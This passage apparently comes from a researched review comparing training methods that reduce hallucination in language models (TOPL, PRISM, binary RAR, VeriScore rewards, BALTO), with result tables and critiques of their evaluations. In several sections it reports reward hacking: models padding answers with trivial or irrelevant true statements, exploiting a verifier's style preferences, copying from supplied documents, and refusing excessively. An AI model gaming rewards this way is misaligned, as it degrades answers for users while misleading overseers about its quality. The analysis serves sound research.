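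In the second test, the researchers took the average difference between faithful and corrupted tokens along the $c_i$ directions, passed it through the $v_i$, and added varying amounts of the result to the model's internal states while it wrote. Subtracting the result made summaries less faithful, and adding it made them more faithful up to a point. This is decent evidence that the adapters contain a direction that affects faithfulness. But the whole-summary version and DPO also had usable directions, so the test does not explain why TOPL does better. The researchers suspect that the other methods are worse at detecting when to apply them, but call the link only a correlation.

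### TOPL and its whole-summary twin

The main evaluation used up to 300 documents from each of 11 summarization datasets that were absent from training. The model Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored each sentence of a summary from 0 to 1 for how well the document supported it, and the summary's score was the average over its sentences. This model was not used in training, unlike the toxicity classifier in Wu and colleagues' experiment or the annotator behind Mask-DPO.

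SOPL, the whole-summary version of TOPL, also trains a classifier and then discards it, but it learns only one label per text, either corrupted or original. In the main comparison on Qwen3-8B, TOPL scored 0.8706, supervised fine-tuning 0.8530, DPO 0.8473 and SOPL 0.8434. The fuller results below differ slightly because they come from a separate set of averages. The ranges presumably reflect variation between training runs.

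| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 0.8726 ± 0.0085 | 0.8619 ± 0.0009 | 0.8398 ± 0.0078 |
| TLDR | 0.8533 ± 0.0132 | 0.8510 ± 0.0022 | 0.8327 ± 0.0090 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.8370 ± 0.0101 | 0.8658 ± 0.0007 | 0.8300 ± 0.0007 |
| Token-level DPO | 0.8057 ± 0.0003 | 0.8542 ± 0.0050 | 0.7887 ± 0.0024 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.8511 ± 0.0035 | 0.8555 ± 0.0003 | 0.8221 ± 0.0043 |
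| DPO | 0.8473 | 0.8563 | 0.8123 |
| SOPL | 0.8434 | 0.8143 | 0.8160 |

TOPL beat SOPL on all three models, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the token-level signal is critical. The Qwen result supports this less than it seems to, because TOPL adapted only the first 30 of the model's 36 layers, while SOPL adapted all of them. Their own search over layers showed that including the last layers helps little and can do harm.

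The choice of layers could account for a good part of TOPL's lead over SOPL on Qwen. TLDR, an earlier method that also trains a classifier on token labels, adapts every layer, as SOPL does on both Qwen and Gemma. On Qwen, TLDR scores only 0.010 higher than SOPL, which is less than the variation in TLDR's own score. On Gemma, the difference is 0.017.

The Llama comparison is better evidence because TOPL and SOPL adapted the same layers with the same learning rate, and TOPL beat SOPL by 0.048. Token labels clearly made a better classifier-based method in that case, although the batch sizes apparently differed. The benefit may come from knowing where the errors are or just from having more labels. TOPL had 2.9 million labels, while one label for each original and corrupted text would give SOPL at most about 70,000. A useful control would label every token of a corrupted summary "corrupted",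 which would keep the number of terms in the loss but remove the information about where the errors are.

SOPL is also a weak example of whole-answer training, since ordinary fine-tuning beat it on all three models and DPO beat it on two. TOPL beat the better of those two methods by 0.022 on Qwen, 0.006 on Llama and 0.018 on Gemma. But on new passages from FAVA itself, TOPL trailed both on Gemma, scoring 0.812 against 0.837 for fine-tuning and 0.848 for DPO.

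Not all methods described as "token-level" benefit either. Unlikelihood training was the best method on Llama but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen. Token-level DPO did worst on Qwen and Gemma, though it has no token labels. So how a loss uses the labels matters at least as much as having them.

### What the labels contribute

Huang and colleagues altered the labels to see which of their properties mattered. Raising the proportion of corrupted tokens from about a third to two thirds made little difference on Qwen. Training only on faithful tokens did noticeably worse than training on a similar number of tokens split evenly between faithful and corrupted, since a classifier that sees only one label can succeed by always giving the same answer. This shows that the model needs contrast between right and wrong, but SOPL also provides contrast between whole summaries.

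Assigning the labels at random badly damaged Llama and Gemma, as one would expect if TOPL works by teaching the model what is faithful. But Qwen still performed better than before training. Random labels contain no information about where the errors are, so some of Qwen's gain must come from another effect of the training.

Qwen models have behaved oddly like this before. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review a dispute over reinforcement learning in which random rewards raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math by 21.4 points but did not help other model families. Researchers disagree about the reason, which may not apply to a classifier. Even so, any experiment that trains a Qwen model with a new signal should include a random-label control, and the results on Llama and Gemma deserve more weight than the headline results.

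### Summary length and the average over sentences

A model can also raise its score by changing how much it writes. On Qwen and Llama, TOPL's summaries were often shorter than those from ordinary fine-tuning. On Gemma, they were slightly longer (4.6 sentences against 4.5) and still more faithful, so brevity cannot explain the whole gain.

Padding is the bigger risk because, as with Wu and colleagues' factuality score, adding safe sentences raises the average without correcting any errors. The original Gemma model's summaries averaged only 3.5 sentences. TOPL made them about a third longer, which could explain some of its improvement over that model.

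To address the problem, Huang and colleagues had the judge score each summary as a whole for some of the methods. TOPL again came first on the unseen datasets for all three models, so padding probably doesn't explain its lead. But neither way of scoring measures whether a summary includes the important points, so a model that copies a few safe sentences from the document would score very well on both.

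TOPL also worked for translation. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on four language pairs with word-level quality labels and tested it on the same pairs in another dataset. On XCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, TOPL scored 0.930, TLDR 0.923, ordinary fine-tuning 0.919 and unlikelihood training 0.897. Translation errors differ from those in FAVA, so the method seems fairly general. But the researchers didn't compare it with DPO or SOPL here, and they tested only Qwen, without a random-label control.

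### A small penalty on risky facts

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps the next-token loss, which TOPL avoids entirely, and adds a penalty where the training text makes a doubtful claim. Its data pairs real requests to chatbots with new answers from the model DeepSeek-V3. An automatic process extracts the individual facts in each answer, marks the words that state them, and gives every sentence a risk from 0 to 1. A sentence that depends on a riskier earlier one inherits the higher risk, which partly addresses the problem of errors that build on each other.

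The penalty is the one from unlikelihood training, but it applies to the very token that ordinary fine-tuning is trying to raise:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t a_t \big[-\log(1 - p_t)\big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the token in the training text, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of tokens that state facts, and $a_t$ is the sentence's risk for those tokens and zero for all others. If a token has probability 0.9, its sentence has risk 0.5, and $\lambda = 0.1$, fine-tuning gives the token a weight of +1 and the penalty gives it a weight of −0.45, ignoring that the two parts of the loss divide by different token counts. The model still learns the claim, but less confidently.

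Two further conditions set $a_t$ to zero unless the token is the model's first choice and would remain so if its probability were reduced in proportion to the risk. A risk of 1 would reduce the probability to zero, so the second condition always fails for the riskiest tokens and they receive no penalty. As defined, PRISM can therefore restrain the model only on claims of intermediate risk.

| Model | Training | Factual average | General average |
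|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | fine-tuning | 74.01 | 75.35 |
| | PRISM | 74.49 | 77.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | fine-tuning | 72.98 | 73.86 |
| | PRISM | 75.73 | 77.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuning | 71.47 | 47.31 |
| | PRISM | 72.91 | 47.97 |

The factual average combines a hallucination detector's score with scores on two sets of factual questions, which the models answered using retrieved documents. The general average covers knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. PRISM improved both averages on every model. Most of the general gain on Qwen3-8B came from an instruction-following test on which ordinary fine-tuning scored unusually low (45.7, against about 61 for PRISM and each of the two other methods compared).

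Removing the restriction to fact-stating words barely changed the factual average on Qwen3-4B, from 74.49 to 74.33, but cut the general average from 77.06 to 72.97. If that holds up, the main benefit of a local penalty is that it leaves other abilities alone, which is what Sarkar and colleagues argued for image descriptions. Xu and colleagues also conclude that the penalty works best when used conservatively. On the same model, they varied $\lambda$:

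| $\lambda$ | Factual average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.01 | 75.35 |
| 0.01 | 73.65 | 74.23 |
| 0.1 | 74.49 | 77.06 |
| 0.5 | 73.81 | 73.33 |
| 1.0 | 74.10 | 73.85 |

The larger values of $\lambda$ lowered the general average, but so did $\lambda = 0.01$, which should hardly differ from no penalty. That setting also lowered the factual average by almost as much as $\lambda = 0.1$ raised it. Differences of this size may therefore be mostly noise between training runs. The drop from the restriction to fact-stating words may also be noise, because most of it came from the instruction-following test, whose score also fell by seven points at $\lambda = 0.01$.

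## One true-or-false verdict for the whole answer

All the supervised methods above depend on labels for individual words. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, first posted in October 2025, describes a single reward for the whole answer. An answer earns 1 if the documents retrieved for the question contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced hallucinations more than a reward that checks every claim separately, and it reduced helpfulness far less.

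This is the best evidence so far for a coarse signal, but it only supports judging the answer as a whole, because GRPO spreads both rewards evenly over the answer.

### From web pages to a verdict

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4.1 selected prompts whose answers contain checkable facts. For each prompt, the researchers saved at most ten web pages from a Google search, and they dropped prompts with fewer than three reliable pages. After the model writes an answer, a keyword search picks eight passages from the saved pages. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then reads the passages, the prompt and the answer, and returns 0 or 1 with a short reason.

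Under its instructions, the verifier does not count omissions as errors. It also accepts any statement that the eight passages don't contradict, so an invented detail that they don't mention goes unpenalized. The reward therefore measures something weaker than truth. The researchers call this reward the binary retrieval-augmented reward, or binary RAR.

GRPO compares eight answers to each prompt. If a share $p$ of them pass, the advantages are

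$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When only one of eight answers passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced the finer alternative, VeriScore, as an evaluation measure. A language model first extracts the verifiable claims from an answer. *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines these as descriptions of a single event or state, with the necessary modifiers, that reliable sources could confirm. VeriScore then searches for evidence on each claim and checks whether it supports the claim. When VeriScore is used as a reward, it is the share of claims with support, so an unsupported claim lowers the reward even if nothing contradicts it. Eight faulty answers usually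 still get different rewards, because they rarely have exactly the same share of supported claims.

Checking claims separately is also slow. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that the original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer, and that running the steps in parallel on 32 GPUs cut this to under five seconds. Binary RAR needs only one verifier call per answer and no new web searches during training.

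### The KL penalty and the all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes a proof that binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. The reason is visible in the standard solution for a reward with a KL penalty. The policy that maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

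where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Under a binary reward, every passing answer has its probability multiplied by the same factor. If the reference model was twice as likely to write one passing answer as another, the trained model will be too. The reward therefore gives no reason to change the style of answers that were already acceptable.

A proportional reward changes these ratios. With $\beta = 0.003$, a difference of 0.05 in VeriScore between two answers multiplies their relative probability by $e^{0.05/0.003}$, about 17 million. The difference might come from a real error or from a true fact that the search failed to find.

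However, the result does not guarantee that answers will stay the same length. Suppose each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, and the reference model writes five-claim and thirty-claim answers equally often. About 59% of the short answers are free of errors, but only 4% of the long ones are. If training removes every answer with an error and keeps the rest in their original proportions, 93% of the remaining answers are short.

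The strength of the penalty mattered a great deal in practice. With $\beta = 0.001$, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which pass easily, and its helpfulness score fell, whereas it remained informative with $\beta = 0.003$. The formula alone doesn't explain the difference, since at either value the optimal policy would almost never write an answer that fails. The penalty probably matters because it affects training long before the model reaches any optimum.

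### Results on two sizes of Qwen3

The long-form hallucination rate below is the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and descriptions of other real-world entities. The short-form rate is the share of questions answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA (factual questions about entities of varying popularity) and GPQA. AlpacaEval tests helpfulness by having GPT-4.1 compare answers, with a correction for length. The last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

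| Model | Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| | DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| | VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| | binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| | DPO | 58.7 | 68.5 | 39.6 | 58.1 |
| | VeriScore reward | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
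| | binary RAR | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

Not every whole-answer judgement reduces hallucination. When the reward was a language model's rating of each answer's general quality, the 8B model's long-form hallucination rate rose to 65.4%.

The two factuality rewards perform similarly on long answers at 8B, though binary RAR has a much wider lead at 4B. At 8B, they are nearly equal on entity descriptions (29.2% for binary RAR and 29.5% for VeriScore), and the gap comes from biographies (45.8% and 51.7%). VeriScore did no better than binary RAR even though the long-form test extracts and checks claims with the same prompts as the VeriScore reward, which ought to favour VeriScore. However, the VeriScore runs lasted only 1,000 steps, against about 2,000 for binary RAR, because the researchers stopped them early to limit the damage to other abilities.

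Most of that damage was to helpfulness. At 8B, VeriScore training lowered the general average by two points, and about 1.6 of those points came from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another test in which a language model judges open-ended answers. Mathematics and programming scores hardly changed.

Binary RAR also seems to have removed errors without removing much knowledge. On biographies, the 8B model's average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims fell from about 21 per biography to 5. In the experiment described earlier, the model trained with Mask-DPO lost more than a quarter of its correct facts on the same kind of task, although the models and fact checkers were different.

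### Learning to say "I don't know"

The large drop on short questions comes from refusals. After training with binary RAR, the 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. Its correct answers also fell, from about 20% to about 18%. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy barely changed (20.2% before training and 20.6% after), so the model had learned when to refuse without learning new facts.

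The reward allows this because it gives 1 to both correct answers and expressions of uncertainty. The usual binary reward for short questions gives 1 only to correct answers, and *TruthRL* (2025) shows that training with it quickly reduces refusals to almost zero. *TruthRL* prevents this with a three-valued reward that scores a refusal between a correct answer and a wrong one.

Under binary RAR, a model could earn a perfect reward by refusing every question, but the formula for the optimal policy shows why training need not lead to this. Suppose the reference model answers one question correctly 90% of the time, refuses 1% of the time and is wrong 9% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves it correct 99% of the time. On another question, it is correct 2% of the time, refuses 8% of the time and is wrong 90% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves it refusing 80% of the time.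 Refusal becomes the more likely response only where the reference model was already more likely to refuse than to be right. This requires a starting model that sometimes refuses to answer, as Qwen3 did.

Training may still make the model refuse too often. In *KARL* (2026), fixed three-valued rewards led to so many refusals early in training that the model never recovered. In a group where every other answer is wrong, a refusal gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is higher than that of a wrong answer. This also happens under binary RAR, where the refusal gets the full reward.

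The short-form results, like those for the yes-or-no questions about images, provide little evidence about granularity because each answer contains only one claim to judge. VeriScore's higher rate of 42.3% more likely reflects how the two rewards score refusals, which contain no claim that a search could support.

### How partial credit goes wrong

An answer with eight supported claims and two false ones has a VeriScore of 0.8. If the model adds ten safe generalities, the score rises to 18/20, or 0.9, even though both errors remain. The binary reward stays at 0 until both errors are gone. The model trained with VeriScore padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question and with broad statements that were trivially true.

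This argument only covers padding. The binary reward gives a model a stronger incentive to shorten its answer to one safe sentence, because doing so raises the binary reward from 0 to 1 and the other reward only from 0.8 to 1. The researchers write in their lay summary that models cannot exploit binary RAR with vaguer or shorter answers, but their run with a weak KL penalty produced very short answers.

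VeriScore's treatment of unsupported claims is probably another cause. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A reward that wrongly rejects so many claims encourages the model to avoid facts that are hard to look up, even true ones. Binary RAR penalizes such facts only if a passage contradicts them.

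The researchers behind binary RAR tried three rewards that lie between the two:

- Giving 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5 still made the model sensitive to style and less helpful. An answer just below the threshold can cross it by adding safe claims, and an answer well above it can keep several errors at no cost.
- Counting the share of claims that the evidence does not contradict, instead of the share it supports, led the model to write true but less relevant statements.
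- Replacing the verifier's 0 or 1 with a rating from 0 to 10 led the model to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles. The prompt defines the rating as confidence that the answer has no errors, so it is graded but does not count claims.

They conclude that binary RAR works because it evaluates the answer as a whole and because its verdict is binary. The experiments support the second reason better than the first. They did not test a reward that checks each claim for contradictions and gives 1 only if it finds none. In principle that reward is identical to binary RAR, since an answer is free of contradictions exactly when all its claims are. If it worked equally well, the benefit would come from withholding partial credit, and the size of the unit being checked would not matter. (A later experiment, discussed in the next section, compares binary and proportional rewards with one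 shared verifier.)

### Adding relevance to a claim-based reward

Two months before binary RAR appeared, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* had already identified the problem of irrelevant truths and proposed a different remedy. During early training, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details about his work were available, and went on to give many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward keeps the claim-by-claim check but adds two terms:

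$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term is roughly the share of supported claims, but the extra 1 in the denominator lowers the score of very short answers. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 1/2, while one with ten supported claims out of ten scores 10/11. The second term rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer higher than one from the model before training. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

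The table gives averages over six tests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which first learned from examples of careful reasoning about facts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
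| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Adding the detail term without the relevance term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the answers got worse because the model filled them with general facts that were easy to get right. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. The main model therefore uses precision and relevance, with $\lambda = 0$.

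This partly rebuts the case for binary RAR, because the VeriScore reward in that comparison had no relevance term. The drop on AlpacaEval after training with that reward looks much like the drop in win rate here when the reward is precision alone. A claim-based reward with a relevance term would have been a stronger baseline. But the relevance term judges the whole answer, so the successful recipe judges truth claim by claim and helpfulness over the whole answer. This is much as the hypothesis would suggest, although the recipe still spreads the credit for both evenly over the answer.

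### Later attempts to repeat the results

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with both kinds of reward as baselines for their own method. Their claim-based reward included the detail and relevance terms. They scored the models with the F1@K measure described earlier, averaged over five tests.

| Model | Before training | Claim-based reward | Binary RAR |
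|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, which suggests that much of binary RAR's advantage disappears once the claim-based reward also covers detail and relevance. Surprisingly, neither reward helped the two smaller Qwen models on average. In the original experiment, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all its correct claims about people and dropped three quarters of the unsupported ones. With a target of 20 correct claims, those averages imply that F1 on biographies should rise from roughly 35 to 51 on a scale of 100. Luo and colleagues found that it rose only from 39.90 to 40.05. The training set-up and the model that checked the claims may have differed enough to explain this, but the benefit of binary RAR evidently depends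 on more than the reward.

The claim-based reward has also been hard to reproduce. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports a rerun with about a tenth of the original training. Precision on biographies rose by only 1.1 points and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9, but a run this short cannot show that the method fails. The researchers also found that adding true but irrelevant claims to an answer raises the reward, because the precision term outweighs the relevance term. The trained model included at least one such claim in 36% of its biographies. This was at the low end for methods that wrote long answers, so the model had not yet exploited the weakness much.

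A strict all-or-nothing reward can be worse than either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave 1 only to answers in which no sentence was contradicted *or unsupported*. They also wrote a checklist for each question of the points that a good answer should cover, and used it both to measure answers and, in some runs, to reward them. These are their results for Qwen3-4B:

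| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.208 |
| All-or-nothing support | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.108 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.206 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.292 |
| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.376 |

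The all-or-nothing reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions required. On a second model, a Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.163 and claims per answer from 19.4 to 8.6. Binary RAR uses a milder test, which fails an answer only for a contradiction. This may be an important reason why its biographies kept their correct facts, but no one has yet compared the two tests with everything else equal.

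When Wang and colleagues added the checklist to the support reward, it restored coverage on both models. It works by dividing helpfulness into parts, which makes the judgement of helpfulness finer. Models can still game these rewards in other ways. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that models trained to stay faithful to supplied documents can raise their reward by copying from them, and that common defences only change how the models cheat.

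## Balanced token rewards against whole-answer rewards

Every reward in the previous section became one advantage shared by all the words of an answer. In June 2026, Li and colleagues kept the claim-by-claim check but applied its results only to the words that state facts. Their method, BALTO (Balanced Token-level Policy Optimization), suits answers that draw on supplied documents, because a checker can compare each claim with those documents.

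They began with a pilot on financial questions, which produced the 2.77% rate of hallucinated tokens cited earlier. Despite that low rate, when the answers were grouped by question, 94.7% of the groups contained at least one answer with a hallucination.

### From claims to wrong words

The checker is another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It reads the question, the documents and the answer, and lists the sentences that state specific information, such as figures, names, dates and causal links. It then looks for the matching passage in the documents and marks each claim as correct or incorrect. A claim is incorrect if the documents contradict it or don't contain it.

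For each incorrect claim, the checker also quotes the shortest span of wrong text. If growth is 12% in the documents but 18% in the answer, the checker should quote only "18%". A program finds the quoted text in the answer, ignoring differences in spacing and formatting if necessary, and converts it to token positions. When the checker can't isolate the wrong part, the whole claim counts as wrong.

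Asking for the exact words adds only 3% to the checking time, about 0.12 seconds per answer, because the checker has already identified the errors. Li and colleagues estimate that the extra time lengthens a training step by about 1%.

### Credit that adds up to zero

Let $N^-$ be the number of wrong tokens in an answer and $N^+$ the number of tokens that state supported facts. When both are above zero, the advantage of token $t$ is

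$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is wrong} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it states a supported fact} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This completes the earlier example of a 100-token answer with a wrong figure:

| Tokens | Number | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in BALTO | Total in BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Supported facts | 40 | −1 | +0.075 | +3 |
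| Neutral words | 57 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO divides by the length of the answer, while BALTO divides by the number of factual tokens, here 43. Each wrong token therefore has a weight of about −0.023 under BALTO, compared with −0.01 under GRPO. Because BALTO's positive and negative advantages cancel, the error receives half of the total absolute weight, compared with 3% under GRPO.

If training only penalizes a wrong figure, probability moves to every other possible next token, including vague words and the token that ends the answer. Also rewarding supported facts makes the model more likely to replace a wrong fact with a right one.

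BALTO also drops GRPO's comparison between answers. A flawless answer and a refusal that states no facts both have $N^- = 0$, so all their advantages are zero. This removes the direct incentive to refuse that a binary reward creates.

Balancing the token rewards introduces some bias. Supported facts gain probability only when they appear beside errors, and they gain more when there are more errors. If ten of the 43 factual tokens were wrong, each of the other 33 would get +0.30 instead of +0.075. BALTO therefore makes a true statement more likely even if it tends to lead the model into a mistake, when such a statement should become less likely.

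### Fixed rewards in RLFH

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLFH, BALTO's closest predecessor. In RLFH, the model being trained evaluates its own answers. It splits each answer into statements, compares each statement with Wikipedia passages, and sorts the statements into five classes from correct to wrong, with a middle class for those it can't verify. It also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5.

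A correct statement gets a positive reward at its last token, and a false or unverifiable one gets a negative reward. More informative statements count for more, and each sentence also gets a reward for the information it contains. PPO then passes these rewards back to earlier tokens. Unlike in BALTO, the reward for a correct statement doesn't depend on how many errors surround it.

Wen and colleagues also compared giving the same kinds of feedback after each statement, after each sentence, and as one total for the answer. The scores are the average share of correct facts across three tests.

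| Model | No training | Whole answer | Sentence | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.686 |

Statement rewards did better than whole-answer rewards on both models, but they also made Qwen more cautious. Qwen answered 73% of biography requests before training, 65% after training with whole-answer rewards, and 59% after training with statement rewards. Its average number of correct facts fell from 20.9 to 20.2 and 17.5, respectively. The Llama results are more encouraging. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, statement rewards led to 6.2 correct facts per answer, compared with 3.6 for whole-answer rewards, although errors also rose from 1.4 to 2.1.

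### Four methods and one checker

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on three datasets. ConFiQA has questions about documents that contradict well-known facts, to test whether the model follows the documents. RAGTruth covers several tasks based on supplied text, and FinLLM-Eval has financial questions with many figures.

The experiments compared BALTO with two versions of GRPO and with FSPO. The binary version of GRPO gives an answer a reward of 1 if it has no hallucinations and 0 otherwise, while the proportional version uses the share of correct claims as the reward. FSPO starts from the proportional reward and reverses a claim's advantage when the verdict on that claim disagrees with it. All four methods used the same checker, so differences between them don't come from a better checker.

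Faithfulness here is the percentage of answers with no hallucinated claim. Informativeness is the percentage with at least as many claims as an answer from the untrained model. The Q-Score is the product of the two.

| Model | Training | ConFiQA faithfulness | Q-Score | RAGTruth faithfulness | Q-Score | FinLLM-Eval faithfulness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 68.2 | 68.2 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
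| | binary GRPO | 92.8 | 86.8 | 89.8 | 49.9 | 90.2 | 35.3 |
| | proportional GRPO | 94.5 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 67.9 | 91.7 | 46.9 |
| | FSPO | 94.8 | 92.2 | 73.1 | 62.1 | 59.4 | 48.7 |
| | BALTO | 97.5 | 93.8 | 98.4 | 70.0 | 92.5 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| | binary GRPO | 97.8 | 94.2 | 89.8 | 19.1 | 82.0 | 19.1 |
| | proportional GRPO | 88.0 | 81.7 | 93.1 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 34.1 |
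| | FSPO | 95.8 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 33.2 |
| | BALTO | 99.0 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 53.3 | 88.7 | 37.3 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all six settings. This is impressive because faithfulness is the average of the binary reward, which binary GRPO trains on directly and BALTO never uses. As in the toxicity experiment, finer-grained credit seems to have made the same goal easier to learn. BALTO also improved faster early in training, so some of its lead might disappear in longer runs.

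Several of the margins are small. The faithfulness and informativeness scores for FinLLM-Eval in the table's underlying data are all multiples of 1/133, so the test set probably has 133 questions. If so, BALTO's lead in faithfulness over proportional GRPO on Qwen3-8B is a single answer, 123 against 122. The 6.4-point lead on RAGTruth is much more convincing.

BALTO also differs from GRPO in more than where it places credit. It doesn't compare an answer with the others in its group, gives no credit to flawless answers, and divides by a different number of tokens. GRPO can't be given these changes and keep its credit uniform within each answer, because uniform credit that adds up to zero is zero for every token.

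Supervised fine-tuning and DPO did much worse on Qwen3-8B. Each DPO pair consisted of the model's own answer and a minimally corrected version, much like the pairs that worked well for images. On RAGTruth, DPO raised faithfulness only to 52.4% and cut informativeness to 11.6%. Minimal edits evidently don't guarantee good results, and they may have failed here because another model wrote the corrections.

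Results outside the two Qwen models were similar. On Llama-3.1-8B, BALTO again had the highest faithfulness and Q-Score on both datasets tested, though its Q-Score lead on FinLLM-Eval was small, at 48.4 compared with 47.3 for both proportional GRPO and FSPO. The MT-RAG test compares the wording of answers with that of reference answers and doesn't rely on the checker used in training. On this test, BALTO raised ROUGE-L from 23.6 to 28.4, and proportional GRPO raised it to 26.3.

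### Where the untrained model scores higher

The untrained Qwen3-4B has a higher Q-Score than the BALTO-trained version on RAGTruth (62.2 against 53.3) and on FinLLM-Eval (57.1 against 37.3). Taken literally, these scores mean that training made the model worse on two of the three datasets.

Part of the problem is that the Q-Score measures informativeness by comparing each answer with one from the untrained model, so the untrained model scores 100% on informativeness by definition. If it answered each question again, the second answer would have at least as many claims as the first in only 50% of cases, plus half the percentage of ties. By that measure, the untrained model would keep its lead on RAGTruth only if more than 71% of pairs tied, and on FinLLM-Eval only if more than 31% did. Ties that frequent seem unlikely for long answers, at least on RAGTruth.

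The measure also penalizes a model for only removing its mistakes. If the original answer has ten claims and one is false, deleting the false claim leaves nine, and the new answer counts as uninformative. The measure does not penalize a model for replacing useful facts with trivial ones.

A separate judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, compared BALTO's answers with those of the other methods on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. In eleven of twelve cases, the other method won fewer than half of the comparisons. The exception was proportional GRPO with Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, which won 57.7%, less than two standard errors above half with about 133 questions. The judge could also call a tie, and the published formula appears to count only outright wins for the other method. If so, the 57.7% is stronger evidence against BALTO than it would be without ties, and methods that won 45% may have been about as good as BALTO.

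On ConFiQA, two measures of Qwen3-4B's faithfulness conflict after BALTO training. The checker rated 99.0% of its answers as faithful to the documents. Li and colleagues also measured accuracy by matching answers against the one the document supports and the one that is true in the real world, with a score of 50 meaning the two appear equally often. Qwen3-4B scored only 38.6, so it gave the real-world answer more often than the document's. At least one of these measures must fail to capture something important. They agree better on Qwen3-8B, where accuracy rose from 70.6 to 80.2.

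### How good the labels have to be

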